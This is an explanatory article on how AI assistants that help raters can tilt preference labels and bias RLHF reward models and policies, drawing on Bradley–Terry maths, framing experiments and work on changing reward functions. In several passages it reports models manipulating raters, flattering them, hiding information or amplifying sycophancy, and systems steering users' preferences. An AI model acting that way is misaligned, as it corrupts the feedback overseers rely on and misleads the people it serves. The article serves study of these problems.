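# How AI-assisted feedback shapes the preferences that reward models learn from

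## How a reward model learns from judgements, and where an assistant comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its outputs. Developers use it where they cannot write down what makes an output good. Nobody has a formula for a kind tone or a clear explanation, but most people can say which of two explanations is clearer. Developers collect many such judgements, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward in further training.

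Raters are the people who judge the outputs, either as paid annotators or as ordinary users of a product. More and more of them work with an AI assistant that summarises the outputs, criticises them, recommends one or discusses the choice. The assistant can change a rater's answers, which in turn changes the reward the model learns.

### From two outputs to a trained model

A model produces two outputs, A and B, for the same prompt. A rater reads both and picks one, and that choice is recorded as the preference label. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes an early rating screen from the AI company Anthropic on which the rater talked with a model and then chose between two replies. The rater marked the choice on an eight-point scale, but the training used only which side of the middle the mark fell on. Products such as ChatGPT sometimes show ordinary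 users two replies and ask them to pick one. The label is always relative, so if both answers are wrong, it records only which one the rater found less bad.

Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, r. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

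The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. Only the margin matters, because adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. The formula can also be used to estimate the margin from votes. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting margin is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

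Fitting a reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Training does this by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all the labels. A label changes the scores a good deal if it surprises the model, but hardly at all if the model already predicted it with confidence. The model usually gets only a few votes on each of a great many pairs, so it has to generalise from features of the text. If long answers keep winning, the model starts to give higher scores for length itself.

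Finally, developers train the policy, the model that people will use. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving the policy too far from its starting point. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, but the best known of them is based on the same formula.

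### The assumption inside the formula

The Bradley–Terry model allows for raters who make mistakes. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the usual derivation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each option has some utility for the rater, who perceives it with a random error and picks the option that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the logistic formula gives the probability of each choice. The utilities can also be multiplied by a coefficient β that represents the rater's precision. When β is high, the rater nearly always picks the better option, and when it is zero, the rater is equally likely to pick either.

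All of this error is treated as noise around a fixed preference. The formula contains only A and B, with no term for the layout of the screen, the order of the answers, the wording of the question, or anything somebody told the rater a moment earlier. Fitting it therefore means assuming that each label reflects a stable preference that existed before the question and would have been the same under a different question. Kaufmann and colleagues state this assumption openly and contrast it with psychological research finding that people form preferences while answering, so that the method of asking helps to shape the answer.

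The theorem that justifies a single utility score requires preferences to satisfy a few axioms. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert argues that almost none of them hold in RLHF. Preferences change during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular, so that a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the framing of a comparison influences a rater's choice, that influence goes into the same score as helpfulness and honesty. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert adds that raters' preferences shift as they judge many examples in a row, yet training treats every judgement as independent of the last.

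A false assumption can still be a useful approximation. Random variation in raters' judgements mostly averages out over thousands of labels, but the effect of a remark that every rater reads before answering does not.

### One comparison

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a week while on blood-pressure tablets. Answer A says, in three hedged sentences, that a day or two is probably fine for many people, but it depends on the tablets, so the user should ask a pharmacist first. Answer B is six confident paragraphs long. It starts with an unqualified yes, then covers doses, mealtimes and other painkillers. The fifth paragraph contains a warning that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys of people on certain blood-pressure tablets.

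In this example, the rater would choose A without help, but chooses B after an assistant remarks that B is more complete. The choice the rater would have made without the assistant is called the prior preference. The choice the rater actually makes, given the question, the screen and the assistant, is the elicited preference. The reward model learns only from the elicited preference.

### Where an assistant can enter, and why developers want one

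Developers added assistants both for convenience and because models now produce work that people struggle to judge unaided. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts thousands of pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, so a single label would cost far too much. But a second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, could point to a few suspect lines, and a lawyer could quickly decide whether they defeat the client's purpose.

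Without such help, raters judge by what is easy to see. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which raters favoured assertive answers over factual ones because they lacked the outside resources needed to check facts. They also describe a robot-control agent that learned a movement that looked right only from the raters' camera angle. Shah and colleagues suspect that tired or unmotivated raters use length as a stand-in for quality. Each of these habits would favour answer B, so a judgement made without an assistant can't be treated as fully reliable either.

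The help can take several forms.

| Form of assistance | What the rater gets | In the ibuprofen example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A shortened version of the outputs | Two lines on each answer, with or without the kidney warning |
| Critique | A list of faults or strengths | A note that B's opening yes is too strong |
| Suggested label | A proposed verdict, perhaps with a reason | "B is better" |
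| Debate | Two AIs arguing opposite sides | One defends A's caution, the other B's coverage |
| Conversation | An exchange with an AI before the judgement | The rater asks what matters most in medical advice |
| The rated model itself | An exchange with the model whose outputs are up for judgement | The user has been chatting with the bot that wrote both answers |

Critiques are the clearest example of AI assistance. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, raters who had model-written critiques caught more bugs in code than raters who worked alone. But a critique may be wrong, and the rater may be unable to tell. Debate is meant to address this problem. Two copies of an AI attack each other's claims in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose. Researchers have not settled whether this is true. One known problem is that an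 argument may contain a single false step among many true ones, and if neither debater knows which step is false, the honest debater can't show the judge the error.

A suggested label leaves the rater with less work, but its danger is more obvious. Kaufmann and colleagues list seeing a system's own predictions as one of the things that can anchor a rater, pulling the rater's answer towards the prediction.

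Influence from the rated model is different because its own replies are being judged. Kaufmann and colleagues report a concern from the debate over RLHF that the method may give a model an incentive to manipulate its raters so that their feedback becomes easier to satisfy. A separate assistant lacks that incentive unless its developers reward it for getting raters to agree. Lambert mentions a related open question, which he credits to the RLHF researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies. People like answers that agree with them, which is a reason to have someone else judge. But long conversations need a choice at every turn, and a second person can hardly step in each time.

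Shah and colleagues set a high target for all these schemes. The rater's feedback should be as good as if the rater understood all the AI's reasons for producing the output and could reflect without limit on the decision. By that standard, the rater's prior preference has no special authority, though people disagree about whether it should.

### Informing, framing and persuading

The effect of the assistance on the rater matters more for the label than the form it takes. An assistant informs when it adds a relevant fact, such as "Only B mentions the risk to the kidneys." The rater can check this, and it would bear on the choice no matter who pointed it out. An assistant frames when it changes the emphasis among things already in view. A frame here is any feature of how a choice is presented that leaves the options unchanged. For example, "B is more complete" and "A is more careful" are both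 true of this pair, but the first favours B and the second favours A. An assistant persuades when it pushes the rater towards a verdict, as in "B is clearly better, and most doctors would pick it."

Information, emphasis and framing overlap. The remark that B is more complete is new information to a rater who has skimmed B, but only emphasis to one who has read every line. Choosing which facts to mention is also a kind of emphasis. If an assistant accurately lists everything A lacks but nothing that B gets wrong, each item informs the rater, but the list as a whole frames the comparison.

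The kind of influence also doesn't determine whether the result is good, since a fact can be true but irrelevant and a push can be in the right direction. It does affect how much developers can learn about the rater from the label. If the assistant supplies a relevant fact, the label is still good evidence of what the rater cares about, but after a strong push it may mainly reflect what the assistant recommended. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who receives a ready-made answer with a persuasive explanation might simply defer every time, which could cancel the benefit of having a human there at all. Raters over-rely on the assistant when they follow it even though it is wrong, and so do worse than they would without it.

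Perhaps the rater who switched from A to B had first stopped reading B after the third paragraph. Prompted by the remark about completeness, the rater went back, found the kidney warning in the fifth paragraph, and concluded that an answer without it could get somebody hurt. In that case, most people would call the new label an improvement.

But perhaps the rater had read all of B the first time, including the warning, and still preferred A because they thought nobody could honestly answer yes without knowing which tablets the user takes. After the remark, the rater focused on coverage, where B is better, and forgot the objection to the flat yes. In that case the rater learned nothing, and the new label looks very much like a distortion.

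The two answers, the remark and the label are the same in both stories, so the reward model receives the same training example and makes the same adjustment. That adjustment favours whatever B has more of, including the warning about kidneys but also words and certainty.

### Preferences made while answering

Both stories assume that the rater preferred A to begin with, which may not be true. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering the question, based on whatever is salient at the time. If the rater's preference between A and B was constructed, the assistant did not displace an earlier one, because the rater had no real preference before. The idea comes from experiments on gambling and risk that are much older than language models.

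Suppose a safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a risky bet gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both pay a little under $4 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed pairs like this to 173 male students and asked which bet they would rather play. About an hour later they showed the bets one at a time and asked for the lowest price at which each student would sell the right to play. The students chose the safe bet in 51% of pairs but put the higher price on the risky one in 88%, even though someone who prefers a bet should want more money for it. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

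Carelessness does not explain the reversals, because it would have produced errors in both directions, and the opposite reversal was so rare that 83% of the students never made it. Indifference does not explain them either, since students who reversed had rated their original preferences as just as strong as consistent students had. Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people work out each answer. People naming a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the risk. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the prize counts for less.

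The way the experimenters asked for a price also mattered. When they asked another group for the most they would pay for each bet, and used a wider range of bets, reversals fell from 43% of pairs to 27%. Reversals persisted in a third experiment, in which 14 students were reminded of their earlier answers, invited to reconsider, and then played the bets for cash on a roulette wheel. When these students chose the safe bet, they still priced the risky one higher 56% of the time, compared with 11% for the opposite inconsistency. The group was small, but Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino too, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

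An assistant's remark could work in much the same way, by giving the rater a starting point. A rater who starts by considering how complete an answer is, and then adjusts for overconfidence, may well reach a different judgement from one who starts by asking whether the answer is true.

The students with the bets faced two different tasks, but choices can also change when the task stays the same and only its description changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the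 first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the first group's answers into a margin of +0.94 for the certain programme, and the second group's into −1.27. Both groups chose between the same programmes, so neither number can be the stable utility the formula assumes. The betting experiments show individual people switching their preference, but this experiment does not, because the two groups were different people. Tversky and Kahneman compare the effect to viewing two mountains from different places, which should not change their relative height.

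Bets and epidemics differ from chatbot answers in that they come with exact numbers. Without such numbers, a rater comparing two pieces of prose might be more open to framing, though that needs its own evidence. People do have real preferences, and not every effect of presentation corrupts them. Tversky and Kahneman gave another 150 people two decisions side by side. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. Added together, the popular combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular one gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another 86 people were shown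 these totals, all of them chose the better combination. An assistant that added up the amounts would probably have changed most of the earlier answers, and few people would be likely to object.

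## What the reward model learns when an assistant tilts the judgements

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for what a rater hears before choosing, but statisticians have added a similar term for sport. Teams do better at home and chess players do better with the white pieces, so a model that ignores venue or colour gives wrong estimates of the players' strength. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) describes the standard correction, published by Davidson and Beaver in 1977, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the side with the advantage. The log-odds of a choice with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which in the Bradley–Terry model equals the margin. An assistant that favours one answer can be modelled in the same way, by adding a fixed amount to that answer's log-odds.

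### A term for the assistant

Let d be the raters' own margin for A over B, which governs their choices when nobody has told them anything. Let the assistant add β to the log-odds of B. (β stood for a rater's precision earlier, but from here on it is the size of the assistant's push.) Then:

P(A over B, with the assistant) = σ(d − β)

Suppose that d = 0.5 and β = 1 for the two ibuprofen answers. These values, like all those given for d and β below, are illustrative. Without the assistant, 62% of raters choose A. Once the assistant has told them that B is more complete, the log-odds of choosing A drop to −0.5 and only 38% choose it. A reward model fitted to the assisted labels scores B half a point above A, when it should have put A ahead by the same margin.

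The order reverses whenever β is larger than d. If the raters had favoured A by a margin of 4, the same push would have cut A's share only from 98% to 95%, and the model would still have ranked A first. Algebra like this gives the direction of the effect and the conditions for a reversal, but the real size of β has to be measured in experiments on raters.

The labels alone don't determine the size of β either. If 38% of raters choose A, d could be 0.5 with β = 1, −0.5 with no push from the assistant (β = 0), or 2.5 with β = 3. Data gathered only with the assistant identify d − β but not d. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result, that any set of goals fits a person's behaviour, given a suitable account of the person's biases. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem,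 because someone who pursues a goal sensibly behaves just like someone who pursues the opposite goal in a perfectly backward way, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Inferring the goals therefore requires some assumption about the biases that doesn't come from the data.

If we assume that people's choices without the assistant reveal d, a developer can estimate β by collecting some unassisted labels and recording which they are. The advantage of playing white in chess can be estimated in the same way, because players take white in some games and black in others and the organisers record the colours. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) gives the exact requirement for estimating home advantage. However the league is divided into two groups, some team in the first must have hosted a team from the second, and some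 team in the first must have visited one. An annotation project where the assistant always backs the same answer fails this requirement, like a two-team league in which one team never plays away.

The unassisted margin is not always the better one, as the missed kidney warning showed, so "error" below just means distance from d.

### When nobody records who had help

A dataset may mix assisted and unassisted labels without marking which is which. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such unmarked influences hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not given to the reward model. The model can then fit only the average. If half the ibuprofen labels come from assisted raters, A wins 50% of the votes and the model learns a tie, although neither group of raters is indifferent.

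Adding a few unassisted labels doesn't correct this. If one label in ten is unassisted, A's share rises from 38% to 40% and the learned margin moves from −0.50 to −0.40, which still favours B. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that adding a small number of human labels to a large number of biased labels from AI judges does not in general remove the bias. The paper's correction uses the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it, so a developer must know which labels came from people and which from AI.

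Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the averaging leads the model to rank each answer by its average chance of beating the others, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. The ranking depends mostly on how many people prefer an answer, and little on how much each of them has at stake. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from well-off families. Most say they don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the model learns to leave it out, even though the poorer students lose far more than the others gain. An assistant could produce a similar result by mildly swaying many raters with little at stake, who would then outvote the few with a strong reason to prefer A.

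### Why more labels do not help

Larger datasets reduce sampling error, the gap between an estimate from limited data and the estimate that unlimited data would give. If a share p of n independent votes goes to A, the standard error of the margin is about 1 / √(n p (1 − p)). With 100 assisted labels on the ibuprofen pair, the standard error is 0.21 and a 95% interval for the margin runs from about −0.90 to −0.10. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.02 and the interval runs from −0.54 to −0.46. Both intervals centre on −0.5, so the extra 9,900 labels make the developer more confident in the estimate without reducing its error of 1.

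Even that confidence may be too high. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) study how the strain of annotation work affects raters, but their equations also apply here. They note that raters who share an employer and working conditions may not err independently. In their illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and they supply only as much information as 48 independent raters. The same correlation would raise the standard error for 10,000 ibuprofen labels from 0.02 to about 0.09. A shared assistant could plausibly create such a correlation, since everyone reads the same remark. The correlation would make the estimate less precise but would not change the average shift.

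Developers can try to find the tilted labels and discard or discount them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a reliability weight and lets the fitted model discount, or even reverse, the labels it strongly contradicts. The paper also proves a limit on how well this can work. If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even a developer who knows the true margin d exactly will be wrong about whether it was reversed with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 38% for a margin of 0.5. The method also relies on most of the labels being sound. Where an assistant has tilted the majority towards B, the labels that contradict the model are the votes for A, so this kind of correction would tend to discount the wrong ones.

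### How policy training magnifies the margin

At a margin of −0.5, 38% of the raters still chose A, but the trained policy won't necessarily write A 38% of the time. How often it does also depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities depart from the starting model's, multiplied by the KL coefficient, λ. A low coefficient makes the penalty for moving small.

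The policy with the highest reward after the penalty has a known form, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use to study how training distorts preferences. It multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For two answers this gives:

odds of A over B after training = starting odds × exp(margin / λ)

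If the starting odds are equal and λ = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 becomes odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1. Of the times the policy wrote either answer, it would write A more than 99% of the time without the assistant and B more than 99% of the time with the assistant.

| Share of labels with the assistant | Raters choosing A | Learned margin for A | Odds after training (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.50 | 148 to 1 for A |
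| A quarter | 56% | 0.25 | 12 to 1 for A |
| Half | 50% | 0 | Even |
| Three quarters | 44% | −0.25 | 12 to 1 for B |
| All | 38% | −0.50 | 148 to 1 for B |

Policy training magnifies true margins as well as false ones. Xiao and colleagues show that the policy reproduces the raters' split only if the penalty coefficient λ is 1 and the starting model gives every answer equal probability. With no penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to make the policy write the majority answer every time. A λ of 0.1 is plausible, since their own experiments used 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and at that value even slight tilts matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a shift in the vote from 50% to 53% changes the margin by about 0.12, and with λ = 0.1 this would more than triple the odds of the policy writing the favoured answer rather than the other.

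The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approximates. Equal starting odds are also unusual. When Xiao and colleagues had the language model Llama-2-7B write pairs of responses, it usually gave one of them a far higher probability than the other. If the starting model were 1,000 times as likely to write A as B, a learned margin of −0.5 would still leave A about 7 times as likely. If the starting model never wrote anything like B, B's probability would stay at zero, because the formula multiplies the starting probability.

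Developers also have to decide how far to let the policy move, and a large biased dataset could make that decision more harmful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They conclude that developers should allow more divergence as they collect more data. The same growth law holds when labels contain random noise, but the proof assumes that labels depend only on the true reward and chance, so it does not cover labels that an assistant has tilted. A developer who applied the rule to a growing set of assisted labels would let the policy move further towards B.

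### What the push depends on

The ibuprofen pair alone isn't enough to distinguish the assistant's influence from carelessness. If every rater pressed the wrong button, A's share would also fall from 62% to 38%. To tell the two apart, we have to look at what the winning answers have in common across many pairs.

An assistant might pick its favourite by tossing a coin, adding 1 to the log-odds of A half the time and to the log-odds of B the other half. The average share for A is then 60%, and the learned margin shrinks from 0.50 to 0.40, but A stays ahead. An assistant that always backed the answer on the left would have the same effect if the software shuffled the positions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a hidden influence preserves the order of the answers if it averages zero and is equally variable for every answer. More labels do help with this kind of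 noise.

Now suppose the assistant favours whichever answer covers more ground. Let c be a measure of coverage and let the push be β times the difference in coverage. The log-odds of A become:

[r(A) + βc(A)] − [r(B) + βc(B)]

This has exactly the form that the Bradley–Terry model requires, a score for A minus a score for B. The reward model can therefore fit the labels perfectly by adding βc to every score, and no test of fit will reveal a problem. But it then overestimates how much raters value coverage. It will keep rewarding coverage in pairs that no assistant commented on, including letters of condolence, where most people would prefer less.

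Reward models pick up features in this way even without an assistant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and it traces such biases to imbalances between the chosen and rejected responses in widely used training data. According to *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that a label records which response won but not why. It proposes a reward model that scores responses against an explicit list of criteria, which leaves less room to learn a bias the list does not mention. This would offer less protection from the assistant here, since completeness is an obvious criterion to include.

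An assistant might also favour agreement with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when raters' bias towards agreement reaches the policy. They assume unlimited data, so there is no sampling error. When a prompt contains a false belief, an answer can endorse the belief or correct it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the reward model gives endorsing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring endorsement are above zero. In that case, gentle policy training makes endorsement more common. Under stronger training, a few endorsing answers with very high rewards can outweigh the averages.

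Averaging log-odds is different from counting wins. Suppose the endorsing answer takes 55% of the vote in nine comparisons and 10% in a tenth. It wins nine of the ten, but its average log-odds are slightly negative because the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. An assistant that added 0.1 to the log-odds of endorsement in each comparison would make the average positive, while raising the 55% votes only to 57%.

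So far we have assumed that the assistant influences every rater equally. In practice, some people will defer to it and others will ignore it. Suppose the assistant recommends B, a fifth of the raters always follow its recommendation, and the rest vote as they would have anyway. A's share falls from 62% to just under 50%, so the model learns to score the two answers almost equally, even though most of the uninfluenced raters still prefer A.

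A uniform push of 0.5 on every rater would have produced nearly the same vote. The two situations need different fixes. A developer might retrain or exclude a small group of raters who over-rely on the assistant, but would have to change the assistant if it was nudging everyone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot show how preferences are distributed among differing raters, and that this requires rankings of three or more answers.

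The learned score also becomes harder to interpret. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from raters who each choose with certainty but have different personal biases, so a 62% vote means that 62% of people prefer A. The formula still holds, with a new margin, if an assistant shifts all those biases equally, but if it shifts some people's much more than others', the distribution of biases changes shape and a single β no longer describes the assistant's effect.

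## Which preference should count when the assistant can change it

A developer who calls the assistant's effect on the margin an error assumes that the reward model should learn the raters' unassisted judgement. But when raters change their minds partway through a task, the developer has at least two sets of preferences to choose from and needs a reason for picking one.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

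Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change and call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

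M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs, moods and preferences, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change the world, the person or both. In the ibuprofen comparison, the assistant's remark leaves the two answers unchanged but moves the rater from a θ that favours answer A to one that favours answer B.

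The paper's main example is Bob, who uses an AI system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts Bob in an "influenced" cognitive state, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" one. His scores for a single step depend on which state he is in:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

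Natural Bob would not want to see conspiracy theories even when he had come to believe in them, and influenced Bob would want to see them even when he had stopped believing in them. Over ten steps, natural Bob would rate constant influence at −1,000 and being left alone at +100. Influenced Bob would rate them at +1,000 and −1,000. No policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

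One possible solution is to score each step by how Bob feels at that step. The system then maximises the sum of R_θt over H steps, where θt is Bob's cognitive state at step t and H is the horizon. If Bob starts in his natural state, doing nothing scores 10H. Influencing him at every step scores −100 on the first step and +100 on each later one, for a total of 100H − 200. With two steps, leaving Bob alone scores higher, by 20 to 0. With three steps, influencing him scores higher, by 100 to 30, and with ten, by 800 to 100. Longer horizons favour influence because the −100 occurs only once, while Bob's higher scores continue for as long as the interaction lasts.

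Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who switches once, predictably and permanently, from one reward function to another. If the long-run average score after the switch is higher than any average achievable without it, then influencing the person is optimal whenever the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click will recommend clickbait, because the user's later disappointment falls outside the horizon.

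Adding up scores from different cognitive states also assumes that they share a scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in the first state, then inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the second. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But three steps of inaction earn 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the system influences the person even though the person never wanted it to. Reward models fitted to pairwise labels can't easily avoid this mistake, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. That difference is the same in both states, so the labels would look the same too, and they couldn't show whether the second set of scores really is 20 points higher.

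### Fixing the starting point

If later preferences are suspect, a developer could score every step by the person's initial preferences. This works well for Bob if he starts in his natural state, since the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step. If he drifts back to his natural view by chance, the system influences him again, because that is what the initial Bob would have wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model periodically may not fix the problem, since Bob will keep expressing the view that the system reinforces. A reward model trained on assisted labels could start from a view that the assistant produced, and then preserve it.

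Another danger, besides lock-in, is that serving a person's initial preference can turn them into someone who no longer holds it. The paper illustrates this with another character, Derek, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he isn't pursuing it. A system that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him.

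### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose scores count.

| Objective | Scores that count | Best policy when Bob starts in his natural state |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influence him, given three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Influence him |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Leave him alone |
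| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, ignoring all later ones | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the developer considers correct | Depends on the state chosen |
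| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state the person could reach | Leave him alone |

Five of them protect natural Bob, but all eight have faults.

The final-reward objective rests on the reasonable idea that people judge better in hindsight, but it gives no weight to earlier views, so even a single step is enough to make influencing Bob worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF resembles this objective if each word of a reply counts as a step. The rater judges the reply only after reading all of it, when it may already have changed their view. A model can therefore gain by flattering the rater or hiding information, and training experiments have since produced models that learned to influence their raters. An assisted label has the same structure, even when the assistant is a separate system with nothing to gain, because it records the view the rater holds after the assistant's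 remark.

Other objectives try to limit the system's influence by comparing it with what would have happened anyway. The natural-shifts objective lets the person's views develop, which avoids lock-in. But it gives up any improvement the system could bring about, which is the purpose of an AI tutor or therapist, and it still pushes Derek into poetry. The constrained objective forbids any change to how the person's views develop, which leaves the system doing nothing in most of the paper's examples. The myopic objective removes the incentive to change someone for the sake of later reward, but it makes the system less capable, and the system may still choose clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender that picks one video at a time may look myopic, but if it picks each video for its predicted effect on total viewing time, repeated retraining can lead it to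 behave as it would if it planned for the long term.

Under the privileged objective, a developer decides which view is correct, a judgement the other objectives are designed to avoid. Derek's case shows that serving a chosen view can still lead the person away from it. ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, does not require choosing a view. It accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. From the accepted policies, it selects one that no other improves on for some versions without being worse for others. For Bob, only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes such a test by construction, so the rule would often select inaction in real settings too.

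Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a cleverer formula would do better. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and would want it again. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "natural" and "energised" in place of "influenced". Many people who would protect natural Bob's preferences would side with energised Diana, but any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. A developer who wants different outcomes has to judge which influences are legitimate. Labels have the same problem, since both ibuprofen stories end in the same vote for B.

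These are toy examples with numbers the researchers chose, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. If natural Bob truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, one could argue that his score of −100 should become more negative as the horizon lengthens, so that influencing him is never optimal. But influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. The examples also assume that the system knows every version of the person and how each action changes them. Real developers know far less, and even complete knowledge would not remove the disagreement between the versions.

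### Learning that a system cannot steer

The eight objectives differ in whose scores should count. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, instead examine whether a system's actions can affect the scores it learns. Their agent learns its reward function while already acting to maximise it. In the simplest form of RLHF, developers finish collecting labels before policy training begins, but the problem arises if they collect new labels on the trained policy's outputs and then train it again.

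In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1, so the child does better if the parent says "banker". The example has three versions, which differ only in what the parents would say.

- The parents agree, and the child doesn't know on what. Asking either parent reveals a fact that was settled beforehand, so the learning is *uninfluenceable*.
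- Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whomever the child asks, so the child cannot favour it and the learning is *unriggable*. But if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent still determines the career, so the learning is not uninfluenceable.
- The mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and the child knows this. The learning is riggable, because the child picks a career by picking a parent.

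Formally, learning is unriggable if the expected reward function at the end is the same for every policy, at whatever point the agent starts from. It is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning facts about the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

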